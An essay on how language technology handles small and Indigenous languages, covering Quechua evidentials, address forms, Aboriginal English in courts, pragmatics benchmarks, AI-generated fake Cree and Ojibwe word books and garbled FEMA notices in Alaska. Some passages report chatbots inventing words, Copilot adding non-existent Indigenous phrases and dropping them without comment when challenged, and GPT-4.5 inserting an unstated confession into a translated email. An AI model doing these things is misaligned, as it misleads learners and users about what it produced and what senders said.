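A system can translate the first two Quechua sentences as "It is raining". English speakers could add "apparently" to the second, but English grammar doesn't require it. If the reference translation also reads "It is raining", the output gets a perfect score even though it omits the source of the information. "I can see that it is raining" isn't quite right either because, as Faller points out, it makes seeing the main statement, whereas *-mi* only comments on the statement about rain.

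A system translating from English into Quechua has to indicate how the speaker knows something, even when the English sentence doesn't say. Leaving off the evidential ending doesn't avoid this choice, because Faller found that a sentence without one normally implies the same as a sentence with *-mi*, unless the surrounding text is clearly hearsay. A system that translates "It is raining" as *parashanmi* or plain *parashan* therefore presents the speaker as a witness to the rain.

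This rarely matters for the weather, but Faller also quotes a radio report, told with *-si*, in which some people hit and kicked a man and others robbed him. With *-mi*, the announcer would be claiming to have seen the attack. The speaker's commitment also changes. In *The interrogative flip with illocutionary evidentials*, Faller (2024) analyses a statement with *-si* as putting forward a claim without expressing any belief that it is true. A translation could therefore make a witness who passed on a rumour with *-si* appear to vouch for it.

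Scores barely reflect the difference. Written as single words, *parashansi* and *parashanmi* differ in one character out of ten. A speech recogniser that confused them would have a character error rate of 10 per cent on that word, which just meets the standard Meta applied to its speech models. Whole-word metrics would count the word as wrong, but they would penalise a harmless misspelling just as much. An English test sentence with no context also has several correct Quechua translations, and the reference contains only one of them, so a system could lose marks for choosing another.

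"Seen" is a simplification of what *-mi* means. In Faller's full definition, it means that the speaker has the best possible grounds for the kind of fact in question. For an event that anyone could watch, the speaker must have watched it, but for a sister's trip to Lima, hearing about it from her is enough. A speaker may also use *-mi* for general knowledge learned from a teacher, such as the fact that there are elephants in Africa, but must know the subject well enough to say more about it. Somebody who had only heard that there are elephants there, and didn't know that Africa is a continent, would use *-si*.

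It's hard to say which ending a chatbot should use when it gives the same fact. It has been trained on a great deal of text about elephants but has never seen one, and Cuzco Quechua speakers may disagree about whether that gives it authority. If the developer doesn't know that the endings exist, the choice will depend on the training text.

The rules also differ between Quechuan languages. Bendezú-Araujo and Grzech (2025), in *From source of information to speaker commitments*, studied *-mi* in two languages that are distant from Cuzco Quechua and from each other. In Conchucos Quechua, in central Peru, a mother used it to say that her daughter was asleep in another room. She hadn't seen the girl since sending her to bed and was relying on what happened every night. In Upper Napo Kichwa, in the Ecuadorian Amazon, a man who heard footsteps used it to say that it seemed his father was coming.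 Cuzco speakers can't use *-mi* for partial evidence of this kind. Bendezú-Araujo and Grzech conclude that in both Conchucos Quechua and Upper Napo Kichwa, the ending strengthens the speaker's commitment to a claim, whatever the evidence for it. A developer who pooled text from all three languages under the label "Quechua" would train a system on conflicting rules.

Other languages divide up evidence differently. Turkish separates past events the speaker knows about directly from those known indirectly. Tuyuca, an Amazonian language, has five evidentials, including one for things the speaker perceived without seeing.

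### Forms of address, and who may say what

In Hindi, *aap* and *tum* both mean "you", but *aap* is more respectful and distant. In Malayalam, a person speaking to a friend's older sister called Anjana says *Anjana chechi*, her name followed by a word for an older sister. "Anjana" alone is disrespectful, and *chechi* alone is too impersonal. A system that relies on English patterns may lose these distinctions, because English uses "you" and a first name for nearly everyone. Cunningham and colleagues note that some speech systems also clean up their transcripts with rules that delete politeness markers as noise. If the reference transcript has been cleaned up in the same way, the loss doesn't count as an error.

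Even in a language with plenty of data, models need prompting to get etiquette right. Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 translate five work emails from an American employee to a Japanese supervisor, using three prompts of increasing detail. When told only to translate, the model kept the supervisor's first name and added a general honorific, although Japanese business etiquette requires the family name and job title. A prompt that described the sender and the recipient produced family names, and one that also explained Japanese etiquette produced job titles. The more detailed prompts hardly changed how direct the emails were. Two native speakers who were experts in Japanese business communication had checked and refined the prompts, so some of the improvement came from people who already knew the norms.

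The most detailed prompt also led to a more questionable change. The writer of the English email asks for two more days on a report because a dashboard run by a colleague is out of date. The Japanese version adds a phrase meaning "my failure to check properly". Tenzer and colleagues treat this as a typical way of softening a request in Japanese, and a Japanese employee might well have written it. But the American writer had admitted no such failure, and a supervisor could take the phrase as a confession. Adapting a message to local manners can conflict with reporting what the sender said, and a sender who can't read Japanese wouldn't know that the model had added the phrase.

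Other restrictions concern whether the words should be in the system at all. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "productive non-recognition" for cases where a community would rather a system did not recognise or record certain speech, for reasons of cultural protocol, privacy or resistance to surveillance. The Kanien'kéha speakers who objected to the use of dead people's voices had a similar concern. Leaving out a restricted passage is the respectful behaviour here, but it lowers a recogniser's accuracy score because the word error rate counts every missing word as a mistake.

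### Silence and agreement

Some of the most serious evidence about differing norms comes from Australian courts, and it concerns English. Many Aboriginal people speak varieties of English that can be close to general Australian English in grammar and vocabulary but differ in how people ask and answer questions. *Judicial understandings of Aboriginality and language use* (Eades, 2016) describes differences that matter in interviews, including the meaning of silence. People in many Western societies take a pause of more than about a second to mean that a speaker has nothing to say or is inventing an answer, whereas in much Aboriginal conversation silence is a positive and productive part of the exchange.

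The second is gratuitous concurrence, which means saying yes to a question without necessarily agreeing with it or even understanding it. Observers have documented it among Aboriginal people since the mid-1800s. A lawyer who asks a series of leading questions may therefore get yeses that mean very little. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Common difficulties facing Aboriginal witnesses* adds that "I don't know" can be a true answer or a way of disapproving of the questioning.

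Courts have sometimes recognised the consequences. In *R v Kina* (1993), a Queensland appeal court found a miscarriage of justice because the defendant's lawyers had never learned her story and the jury had convicted her of murder without hearing it. None of the lawyers had been trained to communicate with Aboriginal people. The judges cited psychological and personal factors as well as cultural ones, so language was only part of the explanation. Eades (1993) concluded in *The case for Condren* that an alleged confession to police in another murder case rested on a misreading of how the suspect, an Aboriginal English speaker, asked and answered questions. The University of New England's profile of the linguist, *Dr Diana Eades*, lists a 2022 Australian judgment as the first in civil law to recognise gratuitous concurrence and to accept that apparent agreement may not be consent.

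Eades (2000), in *I don't think it's an answer to the question*, documented how a country court in New South Wales silenced Aboriginal witnesses, and how the legal system reproduced and manipulated their lack of social power. Misunderstanding therefore doesn't explain everything that happens in these courtrooms, and teaching lawyers about pauses wouldn't be enough to change it.

In these cases, people misread other people, but software could make the same mistakes more often and with less chance of correction. A voice system that takes one second of silence as the end of a turn would interrupt a speaker who was about to answer. An automated phone line that asked "Do you agree to these terms?" would record a yes as consent. The transcript could be accurate in both cases, because most transcripts don't record pauses and "yes" is among the easiest words to recognise.

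### Tests of current models

In *VakyArth*, Singh and colleagues wrote 578 questions in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, with one native speaker responsible for each language. In the multiple-choice part, the model picks the best of four interpretations, and the wrong options include the literal reading. In the inference part, it decides whether a statement supports a possible conclusion, contradicts it or leaves it open. The model also translates some sentences into English.

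Gemma 4, an open model from Google with 31 billion parameters, performed best overall. It chose the right interpretation 86 per cent of the time but got only 43 per cent of the inference questions right. "Contradiction" was the correct answer to 57.5 per cent of those questions, so always giving that answer would have scored higher.

When models chose a wrong interpretation, it was the literal one 59 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. When an aunt greeted a latecomer in Punjabi with "The VIP has arrived, now we can start the program", all five models took it as a sincere welcome. Because the errors tend towards literal readings, better prompts or training might reduce them.

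The test probably makes language models look worse than they are. Singh and colleagues presented everything in Latin letters because people often type these languages that way, but accuracy on the multiple-choice questions was higher in the native scripts (76.5 per cent) than in Latin letters (70.6 per cent). All five models were open-weight, so the test left out the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each score for a single topic in a single language seems to be based on about ten questions, so only the pooled results are reasonably reliable.

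Singh and colleagues conclude that automatic metrics miss fluent translations that are pragmatically wrong, and they give examples, but their translation results complicate that claim. Native speakers, one per language, rated 416 translations for accuracy, fluency and pragmatic adequacy. COMET, the metric trained on human ratings, agreed well with these speakers (rank correlation 0.86). Agreement was only slightly lower for implicature (0.83) and for words such as "here" and "tomorrow" that depend on the situation (0.81) than for the coherence of a passage (0.88).

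Results for Slovene, which has roughly two million speakers, are better still. In *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice*, Brglez and Vintar (2025) built two multiple-choice tests with 405 questions in total. They gave the larger test, based on Grice's maxims, to both models and volunteers. Of the 79 volunteers who received 50 questions each, 57 returned complete answers.

| | Average accuracy on the larger Slovene test |
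|---|---|
| Slovene volunteers | 0.84–0.85 |
| Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 | 0.81–0.83 |
| Four open models | 0.43–0.79 |

The range for the models covers instructions in Slovene and in English. One of the four open models had extra training in Slovene but still did worse than two general ones. GPT-5 scored 99 per cent on the smaller test, which covered irony, metaphor and humour.

Brglez and Vintar caution that these high scores may not show that the strongest models understand implied meaning in a fairly small language. Both tests are adapted from older ones, and GPT-5 may have seen the originals in training or solved the questions by way of English. Adapting the tests also took a lot of work from people who knew Slovene. In one English joke, a doctor says that a famous French mime "went quietly", meaning both peacefully and without noise. The Slovene word for "quietly" doesn't have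 both meanings, so a literal translation would have been accurate but made no sense as a joke. The translators instead rewrote it around two clowns who left their jobs "without a circus", which in Slovene also means without a fuss.

Multiple choice is also an easy format, because the model only has to recognise a correct interpretation that somebody has already written. In *VakyArth*, every model did better on multiple choice than on inference in every language. Someone using a translation app gets a single output with no list of alternatives.

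These results are limited evidence about the smallest languages. The four languages in *VakyArth* together have more than 800 million speakers, and Slovene is a national language with schools, newspapers and a standard spelling. Most languages are oral and far smaller. For the larger Slovene test alone, Brglez and Vintar relied on a class of master's students and dozens of volunteers, which many smaller communities couldn't provide. Neither *VakyArth* nor the Slovene tests cover evidentials, so the Quechua errors remain a prediction from the grammar. A few Cuzco Quechua speakers could check this prediction fairly easily by judging the endings in a short list of translated sentences.

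### Norms vary within a community

Developers may try to write these differences into a system as rules. The most detailed prompt in the Japanese email experiment described Japan as collectivist and hierarchical and told the model to avoid direct refusals. That prompt may suit an employee writing to a supervisor, but it would make a message between old friends sound absurd.

Keenan (1974), in *Norm-makers, norm-breakers*, found that people in a small community on Madagascar's southern central plateau shared a norm against direct affront, but that women often broke it. Women dominated situations that called for directness, while men dominated those that called for indirectness. A system that applied the rule that Malagasy speakers are indirect would misinterpret many of the women.

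Native speakers don't always agree about what an utterance implies. In the Slovene test, the volunteers chose the expected answer only about two-thirds of the time when a speaker was deliberately obscure or long-winded, and GPT-5 did about equally well. When one native speaker writes the questions for each language, as in *VakyArth*, it's hard to tell whether the expected answers reflect what everybody would understand or only what that person would.

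Eades, who has done much to make Aboriginal ways of speaking known to lawyers, has been careful on this point. The model directions that Eades and the judge Dean Mildren drafted in 1995 for telling juries about them are full of "many", "often" and "may". Even hedged advice is hard to apply to one person. In *Stack v WA* (2004), a trial judge had stopped lawyers from putting leading questions to an 18-year-old Aboriginal witness from Perth, in case he agreed with whatever they suggested. Two of the three appeal judges ruled that this was a mistake, noting that he had done well at school, spoke no Aboriginal language and had sometimes disagreed firmly with the lawyers. The third judge replied that the trial judge had seen and heard the witness, whereas the appeal court had only the transcript.

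Eades thinks all three considered the wrong evidence by asking whether he spoke an Aboriginal language. Someone who speaks only English can still use it in Aboriginal ways, depending mostly on who they grew up with and who they talk to now. An automated phone line would have none of this information about a caller.

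## What does a linguist add to a native speaker's judgement?

A Cuzco Quechua speaker would probably notice at once if a radio announcer used *-mi*, the ending for first-hand knowledge, about an attack the announcer hadn't seen. Explaining the mistake is harder, and the linguist Martina Faller had to compare many uses of the ending to find the rule behind them. A developer can use the speaker's judgement to fix that sentence and the rule to find other sentences to check.

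Native speakers often can't state the rules they follow, just as few English speakers could explain why "the big red bus" sounds right and "the red big bus" doesn't. They may also know only one variety well. The eastern Lombard speaker who audited web text couldn't always tell which spelling system a sentence followed. Some speakers also won't contradict a visitor. Bird and Yibarbuk cite earlier researchers in northern Australia who saw Aboriginal people avoid shame by smiling and nodding at instructions they hadn't understood. Newcomers thought they had understood. If an engineer asks whether a sentence is correct, a speaker may well say yes for the same reason.

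A linguist can examine the same sentence systematically. For example, they can go through a paradigm, the full set of forms a word can take, to find which ones a system gets wrong. Linguists also compare dialects and spelling conventions and trace where a text came from, as one did with the garbled disaster notices a US agency sent to Alaska Native communities.

But a linguist can miss what any speaker would notice. Bird, himself a linguist, was learning Kunwinjku, which about 2,000 people in Arnhem Land speak. He once invited his teacher, the ranger Stuart Guymala, to come and do "language work". The other rangers burst out laughing at his choice of verb, not his grammar. The verb, *durkmiri*, covers ceremonial duties and physical labour, but the two men were going to sit with notebooks and drink tea.

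### How field linguists find out

Field linguists study a language by working with its speakers where they live. Their oldest method is elicitation, in which they prompt speakers for particular words and sentences. The Yan-nhangu recordings used in *Linguistically Informed Tokenization Improves ASR for Underresourced Languages* (2025) are typical. Between 2004 and 2007, five women from the Crocodile Islands of Arnhem Land, whom their community recognised as authorities on the language, translated word lists and sentences, described pictures and video clips, and discussed cultural concepts and practices. A linguist transcribed the recordings and checked the transcripts with speakers.

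Elicitation is the quickest way to fill in a paradigm, because a conversation may go on for hours without anyone needing the form for "you two gave it to us". But people translating from English may copy English word order or accept an odd sentence because they can work out what it means. Bird found formal elicitation impractical in Arnhem Land, where useful expressions came up only while people were doing something together.

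Linguists therefore also record natural speech, which contains things that nobody would think to ask about but is harder to analyse. In fast Kunwinjku, people shorten the phrase for "the children are playing" from six syllables to three, dropping pieces that mark who is acting. Bird, the linguist, dealt with this by respeaking, which means listening to a recording phrase by phrase and repeating each phrase slowly. Guymala, the speaker, corrected the repetitions and supplied the missing pieces until Bird could say the phrase without error. Bird could then identify the roots and endings, an analysis that neither of them had beforehand.

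A second speaker who hasn't seen the original can also do the back-translation into English that some developers left to software. This is the most useful method for developers who don't know the language, because anybody can compare the two English versions. The Hausa translation that turned Planned Parenthood into "planned parents" would fail this check. But the Hindi refusal from the last section would pass, and so would a Quechua sentence with the wrong evidential, because both keep the literal meaning. To catch errors like these, somebody has to ask the second speaker what the sentence implies and who could say it.

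Deciding whose speech belongs in a corpus also takes the knowledge of both native speakers and linguists. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) describes a collection of more than 100 hours of YouTube videos. An Indigenous team led by the researcher Rodríguez Louro counted people as speakers of Aboriginal English only if they used at least two features that distinguish it from standard Australian English. Without such a test, the corpus could easily include people who merely have a general Australian accent. The transcription guidelines raise questions that grammar can't answer, such as how to treat "Blak", a spelling that Indigenous Australians chose deliberately and that an automatic corrector would remove.

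### Fifteen entries from a Plains Cree word book

In 2024, Amazon was selling a series of books that claimed to teach the most frequently used words of various Indigenous languages. Antti Arppe, a linguist at the University of Alberta whose laboratory maintains a Cree dictionary, examined the first entries for Plains Cree, a language of western Canada. He did this because anyone who wanted the books removed would have to show systematically that they were gibberish (Arppe 2024, *AI – Artificial Idiocy, not Intelligence*).

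| Verb in the book | Meaning in the book | Arppe's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| *aya* | have | Largely right, but Cree has several stems for "have" |
| *miyo* | do | Wrong: means "good" or "well" and attaches to a verb |
| *itêw* | be | Wrong: "he or she speaks to somebody" |
| *kiteyimiht* | know | Wrong: perhaps a garbled *kiskêyihtam*, "he or she knows something" |
| *mîcisow* | get | Wrong: "he or she has a meal" |
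| *nitawi* | go | Close, but it can't stand alone as a verb |
| *pimpahtâ* | come | Close: the Cree stem means "run" |
| *niteh* | want | Wrong: "my heart" |

Five of the eight verbs and three of the seven nouns are entirely wrong. The entry for "time" is *amisk*, which means "beaver", and the entry for "thing" is *êkwa*, which means "and". The entry for "sir" is a misspelling of a word for a small strand of hair. Two nouns, "man" and "life", are correct, and two more are roughly right.

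Anyone with a Cree dictionary could have found the beaver error. Spotting the errors in the example sentences takes knowledge of Cree grammar, because Cree puts into the verb much of what English spreads over several words. The book translates "I have a man" as *Niya aya nâpêw*, which puts a separate word for "I" in front of a bare verb, as English does. Arppe gives the Cree verb as *nitayâwâw*. The prefix *nit-* means "I", and the ending shows that the thing possessed is animate, a class of nouns that includes people and animals. Cree uses a different form of "have" for inanimate objects.

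A second example goes wrong in more ways. The book offers *Nimîcisow niso maskihkiy* as "I get two medicines":

1. The verb has nothing to do with getting. It means having a meal.
2. Its parts disagree. *Ni-* marks "I", but *-w* marks "he or she", so the word is something like "I eats". The correct form is *nimîcison*.
3. This verb doesn't take an object. Eating a particular thing requires a different verb, which gives *nimîcin*.
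4. "Two medicines" needs the plural *maskihkiya*.

Correcting the grammar gives *nimîcin niso maskihkiya*, "I eat two medicines". Arppe remarks that a linguist with a superficial knowledge of Cree might write this, and that it would still be unidiomatic. Grammar rules can't improve the sentence further, so a speaker has to say how people talk about taking medicine.

The analysis covers fifteen entries and a brief look at other pages, and Arppe labelled it a work in progress. Arppe wasn't sure whether Cree has an equivalent of "sir" and hoped a colleague would verify and extend the findings. But a Cree author wouldn't make errors in person endings, verb types and plurals through carelessness, and dialect differences don't explain them either. Ruling out dialect matters because a seller could otherwise answer any complaint by saying that the author speaks a different variety.

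Arppe also tried to find out where the text came from. The first fear was that somebody had scraped the laboratory's own dictionary and sentence collection and recombined them. The entries didn't fit that explanation, so Arppe asked the free version of ChatGPT for the ten most common Cree verbs. The answers looked much like the books, with Cree-looking words, occasional correct meanings and nonsensical examples. Even someone who knows no Cree can see the problem by comparing the answers. *Mīhkwā* meant "to play" in one list and "to come" in another, and *mīcisow* changed from the verb "to eat" to the adjective "good". The resemblance makes it likely that a chatbot wrote the books but doesn't prove it.

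### Fake authors, and books that came back

Other people had reached the same conclusion by reading. Laurie McLeod-Shabogesic, who coordinates work on Anishinaabemowin, the Ojibwe language, for the Anishinabek Nation in Ontario, bought a verb book from the series. Becking reported in *Fraudulent Anishinaabemowin resources a serious concern* that the book looked good at first glance but was "riddled with inaccurate translations". Its supposed author, Noah Whitecloud, apparently didn't exist. The series also included Inuktitut and Yurok, and the author's name and home community changed with the language.

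APTN News' *Amazon removes questionable Plains Cree language book* describes a volume on adjectives credited to "Thomas Bear". APTN showed a sample to Kevin Lewis, a Cree teacher from the Ministikwan Lake Cree Nation, who sensed a problem within seconds. The book translated *nikan*, "in the front", as "all", and other words were unrecognisable. Lewis then explained, as a linguist would, that Cree doesn't really have adjectives, since it builds "word sentences" around verbs, and that the spelling standard instructors have developed over decades has no capital letters. He also knew most of the people who publish on Plains Cree and had never heard of Thomas Bear.

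In this case a fluent teacher was faster than the linguist, and more thorough on some points. Arppe's method matters more where there are few fluent readers. The series also covered Norn, a long-extinct language of Orkney and Shetland, and only somebody who has studied the surviving records could check that volume.

Amazon removed the adjectives book and several other titles after APTN News contacted the company. It requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text but relies on them to be honest. The Ojibwe series became unavailable after an outcry on social media, then reappeared under new listings. David Gerhard, head of computer science at the University of Manitoba, told APTN News that he saw no way to police the sellers and that educating buyers was more likely to help.

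Abenaki, a language of Quebec and New England, had the same trouble. Smithsonian magazine's *Can A.I. Help Revitalize Indigenous Languages?* recounts a *Montreal Gazette* report from December 2024 about books on Amazon with wrong translations and words that weren't Abenaki. The errors mostly harm learners, who can't tell that anything is wrong. A French student who buys a bad phrasebook will soon meet French that contradicts it, but someone learning a language with a handful of elderly speakers may not, and will either have to unlearn the mistakes later or teach them to somebody else. Jared Coleman, a computer scientist whose tribal language is Owens Valley Paiute, told the magazine that people soon "start saying things wrong".

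### Whether newer models still invent words

Linguists add something to a native speaker's judgement, though the evidence is patchy. In December 2025, The Point's *What teachers need to know before using AI for Indigenous education* described asking Microsoft Copilot for a Welcome to Country, a ceremonial greeting that traditional owners give in Australia. The chatbot correctly distinguished it from an acknowledgement, which anybody may give. It then added unrequested phrases in an Indigenous language, using words that don't exist, and removed them without comment when challenged.

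More systematic tests give similar results. *Measuring Linguistic Competence of LLMs on Indigenous Languages of the Americas* (2026) covers five families of models, including GPT and Gemini, and 13 languages. The models had to identify the language, fill gaps in Spanish sentences with the help of an Indigenous-language translation, and classify grammatical features. A few combinations of model and language did consistently well, but many scored close to chance. In June 2026, the First Peoples' Cultural Council, a public body in British Columbia, and the Endangered Languages Project issued a statement with the researcher Aidan Pine, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization* (Pine, 2026). They wrote that, to their knowledge, almost no AI technology can reach English-level quality in any Indigenous language. They also want companies to say whether both qualified speakers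 and language experts review a model before release.

A model can also fail even when it is given the grammar rules. *LingGym* (2025) tested whether models could choose the missing word in a sentence when the other words were labelled and the relevant rules explained. The strongest set-up used a version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. In a sentence from Moloko, a language of Cameroon, meaning "I see my three goats that you gave to me", the model chose the verb form for "gave to you", the same kind of mistake as the Cree "I eats". In Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia, it chose the word for "great" where the sentence needed "gladly", which makes some sense in English but breaks Kalamang grammar.

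Stronger models seem to make less obvious errors. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) gave models, including GPT-5, a formal grammar to translate with. When GPT-5 got a word wrong, it usually substituted a real word of the target language with a different meaning, and less often misspelled or invented one. If the same pattern holds in natural languages, a learner's book from such a model would contain fewer strings like *kiteyimiht* and more real words with the wrong meaning, such as "beaver" in place of "time". A spelling checker would accept these words, and only a reader of the language would notice the mistake. None of these tests covers the newest models, which may well do better, particularly in languages with more text online.

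Building linguistic knowledge into a system can rule out some errors. Linguists annotate sentences with glosses, which are labels for each meaningful part of a word. The Mayan word *xqil*, "we saw it", has parts that mark a completed action, "we" and "see", while "it" is silent. Programs now produce such labels automatically. *CWoMP* (Alper, Rice and colleagues, 2026) reports how often an earlier program, GlossLM, used labels absent from its training data for the language. The rate was between 0.4 and 7 per cent for six languages but 45 per cent for Gitksan, a language of British Columbia with only a few training sentences. The paper's own program can choose only from a list that includes labels people have added, so it can't invent any. This restriction can also exclude correct labels, because GlossLM's unfamiliar labels were sometimes right. For example, it guessed "police" in Gitksan,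 probably because the word is a loan from English.

Coleman's tool for Paiute takes a similar approach to whole sentences. It instructs a language model in the vocabulary and grammar. Coleman told Smithsonian magazine that the tool's output is always grammatical but may express an idea in a roundabout way. Here too, a Paiute speaker has to judge whether anyone would put it that way.

### A million words of Kunwinjku

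Fieldwork can also show that developers have misunderstood what people would use a system for. In 2016, Bird went to Arnhem Land hoping to collect a million words of transcribed Kunwinjku and to provide the usual technologies for the language, such as speech recognition and translation. A linguist or engineer could easily have defended this plan, since the language lacked text.

Almost nobody wanted to take part. People agreed to record stories and then didn't come, or came to say that something else was happening. When Bird talked to elders about language technology, they changed the subject or politely drifted away. He later ran six two-week workshops with his students over three years. Participants showed some interest in transcribing recordings but soon tired of it.

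Meanwhile, a local elder adopted Bird, which gave him a place in the kinship system that determines how people address one another. He drilled himself on the terms, and learning them took most of a year. Dean Yibarbuk, the senior elder who worked with him and speaks 16 languages, explained that an outsider who calls out "Dean" in the homelands is being rude, as if pointing at someone. Yibarbuk then invited Bird to a remote settlement of about 50 people to help with its school and its ranger programme, which manages the land through controlled burning. People there wanted children, young rangers and newcomers to learn what the elders knew.

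The tools that came out of this were very simple. Bird designed an app for remembering what to call people, but found that taking a portrait of a new acquaintance was too awkward. A year later he realised that a selfie of both people would do, with a short recording of the terms they used for each other. For vocabulary, Bird said a phrase into a phone, perhaps wrongly, and the person beside him corrected it. This works because people who politely accept a wrong sentence from an expert will often correct a learner.

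Bird also recorded tours of the settlement with eight people. He led each of them to the same 18 places, and they explained in Kunwinjku what was there. The tours produced about 100 minutes of speech, a tiny corpus by engineering standards. It is deliberately incomplete, so a newcomer has to stand in the right spot and ask somebody what the words mean. Everyone wanted to take part, unlike in the earlier recording sessions.

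Bird and Yibarbuk trace the misunderstanding to the word "language". The Kunwinjku word *kunwok* covers speech and stories, and the knowledge and land that belong to them. When people said they wanted to teach *kunwok* to children, an outsider might have offered a grammar app, which would have taught only a small part of what they meant. Yibarbuk preferred Bird to mix Kunwinjku words into English, because they could then discuss local subjects without getting stuck. A corpus of pure, carefully transcribed Kunwinjku would have left out this way of talking, which people used every day.

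This is one settlement's experience, told by the two people most involved, and other communities want different things. Moose Cree First Nation in Ontario led the making of its own dictionary, as La Converse describes in *New Community-Led Dictionary Helps Endangered Moose Cree Language Thrive*. Bird also draws a broader moral argument from Arnhem Land about who owns a language, but the practical finding doesn't depend on it. He had decades of experience with small languages and still arrived with the wrong plan, and it took him years of living there to see why. *It's how you do things that matters* (2024) reports that all the researchers interviewed, who work with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities, gave the same advice, that projects "must start with a community need" and that recognising one takes a long relationship.

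### When linguists decide from above

Linguists have also made top-down decisions. Flavelle and Lachler (2023) write in *Strengthening Relationships Between Indigenous Communities, Documentary Linguists, and Computational Linguists* that academic concerns came first for most of the history of work with Indigenous communities, and that many communities felt exploited. Researchers needed publications and secure jobs, while communities needed teaching materials and new speakers. Early collectors sometimes took the recordings away. In 1890, the anthropologist Jesse Walter Fewkes recorded Passamaquoddy songs and stories in the north-eastern United States, some of them sacred and not for outsiders. According to Smithsonian magazine, the tribes had no access to the recordings for nearly a century.

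Linguists' decisions about spelling affect more people than their other decisions. Bird found that Kunwinjku's new standard orthography had undermined people's confidence in writing, because they now knew that there was a correct way to spell and that they didn't know it. Several of Bird's guides were glad that the tours involved no writing. A spelling standard makes a language much easier to process by computer, but this one made some speakers less willing to write.

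The dispute over alphabets in Guatemala was more openly political. Outsiders had designed many of the alphabets for the country's more than twenty Mayan languages. The Summer Institute of Linguistics, a Protestant organisation that translates the Bible, based its alphabets on Spanish spelling, writing the same *k* sound as *c* before some vowels and *qu* before others. In the 1980s, Maya organisations insisted on choosing the alphabet themselves. In 1987, the government adopted the unified alphabet they supported, which uses *k* throughout, over the Institute's objections. Both systems could represent the sounds, but the two sides disagreed about whether Mayan languages should look like Spanish and who had the right to decide.

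Maya scholars challenged university linguists too. Demetrio Cojtí, a Kaqchikel Maya scholar, argued in 1990 that a linguist working on Mayan languages in Guatemala could either be complicit in colonialism or campaign for the languages' equal rights. Nora England, an American linguist who trained Maya researchers for decades, took their demands to colleagues abroad, including that speakers should become linguists of their own languages. Many of the Maya who argued for the new alphabet had studied linguistics, and they wanted to use its skills without accepting the authority of outsiders.

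### Why linguists and technologists seldom work together

Linguists' knowledge is useful to people who build language systems, but the two groups have achieved little together. Documentary linguists, who record and describe little-studied languages, and computer scientists have discussed collaborating for more than 20 years, with few practical results. Bird and Yibarbuk describe how the relationship has changed. Computer scientists first offered to help linguists organise their dictionaries and texts. Later they asked linguists to work with speakers to produce training data. More recently, they have developed methods that need hardly any annotation and so bypass linguists.

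*Understanding the Gap* (Gessler, Palmer and von der Wense, 2025) surveyed 30 documentary linguists and 19 language technology researchers and interviewed 17 of them. Twenty-four of the linguists were interested in collaborating, as were all 11 of the technologists whose tools nobody had yet used in documentation, so mutual dislike doesn't explain the gap between the two groups. The sample came from professional networks and mailing lists, so it probably over-represents people who already cared about the subject.

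Different career demands make it hard for linguists and computer scientists to work together. Computer scientists publish many short papers, each taking a few months, and can then move on, while a linguist may spend a decade on one language. One technologist said that colleagues saw little attraction in working on "languages that nobody cares about" when they could work on ChatGPT for English. A linguist complained of putting far more into joint projects than came out of them. Some also worried that technologists would not protect recordings as carefully as speakers had been promised. A technologist in the survey had stopped work when a community asked for time to decide whether its children should use the internet. Seven months later the community had still not answered, and the technologist's employer reviewed progress every three months.

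The tools are also hard to use. Thirteen of the 19 linguists who had never tried one said they didn't know how to set it up, but seven of the 11 technologists whose tools had never been used thought a linguist could manage them. When a tool was used in a real project, its maker usually ran it, and all seven makers who had done so said nobody could have deployed it without them. Of the 11 linguists who had used a tool, six saved time, four lost time and one broke even. Four of the six who saved time had a technologist's help. Moving data between the tool and the programs linguists normally use often cancelled out the time saved.

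Flavelle and Lachler add that the two groups rarely take courses in each other's subject. The usual computing methods also work badly for small languages, which have little text and no single standard, and whose speakers may value the local differences that a developer would like to remove. Documentary linguists often end up as go-betweens because they know both sides, though nothing in their training prepares them for it. Flavelle and Lachler cite a well-funded programme at Canada's National Research Council as evidence that all three groups can work together, but doubt that countries with less research money could copy it.

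Automatic glossing programs have become more accurate since then and now score well on tests, but Shandilya, Buchholz and Palmer (2026) report in *GlossAssist* that few field linguists use them. Linguists can't see why a program chose a label and have no easy way to correct it. *GlossAssist* displays the dictionary entries behind each suggestion and adds every label the linguist accepts to the list it draws on for later suggestions. Shandilya and colleagues acknowledge that a tired annotator may accept a convincing but wrong label, which the program would then offer again. They plan to test the tool with working field linguists but have not yet done so.

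## What has happened when no speaker checked?

The fake Cree word books reached people who had chosen to buy them, but in the autumn of 2022, text of similar quality went out in the US government's name to people whose homes had just been damaged by a storm.

### Disaster notices in Alaska

The remains of Typhoon Merbok struck western Alaska in September 2022, flooding villages and destroying fishing and hunting camps that families rely on for food. Residents could apply to the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) for money. About 10,000 people in the region speak Central Yup'ik, also called Yugtun, and about 3,000 people further north speak Iñupiaq. FEMA hired Accent on Languages, a company in Berkeley, California, to translate news releases and instructions for applicants into both languages.

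Julia Jimmie, who grew up speaking Yugtun and translates for the public radio station KYUK, couldn't understand the Yup'ik versions. Neither could speakers from Nelson Island and Chevak or speakers of Siberian Yup'ik, so the company hadn't simply picked the wrong dialect. Tara Sweeney, a former assistant secretary of Indian Affairs whose great-grandfather devised the Iñupiaq alphabet, pointed out that the Iñupiaq versions contained the letter "e", which Iñupiaq doesn't use.

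Gary Holton, a linguist who had documented Alaska Native languages for 20 years, traced the Yup'ik words to a collection of folklore from the Russian Far East. He told KYUK, for *Lost in translation*, that somebody had copied whole phrases from it. The translation rendered the heading "State News Desk" as "when she said so, the dog ran farther off from the curtain", and turned a passage about the Small Business Administration into a remark about drawing a line on the ice.

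Ekaterina Rubtsova had collected the material in the 1940s by interviewing people on the Chukotka Peninsula, across the Bering Strait from Alaska. KYUK dates its publication to the same decade. In the Associated Press report *‘Your husband is a polar bear, skinny’*, Thiessen (2023) instead names a 2011 edition and adds that the Alaska Native Language Center had put the texts online. Holton searched them and found "hit after hit". He thought somebody had grabbed words from the collection and put them in random order, which he found offensive because the words belonged to people who had recorded their lives for others to learn from.

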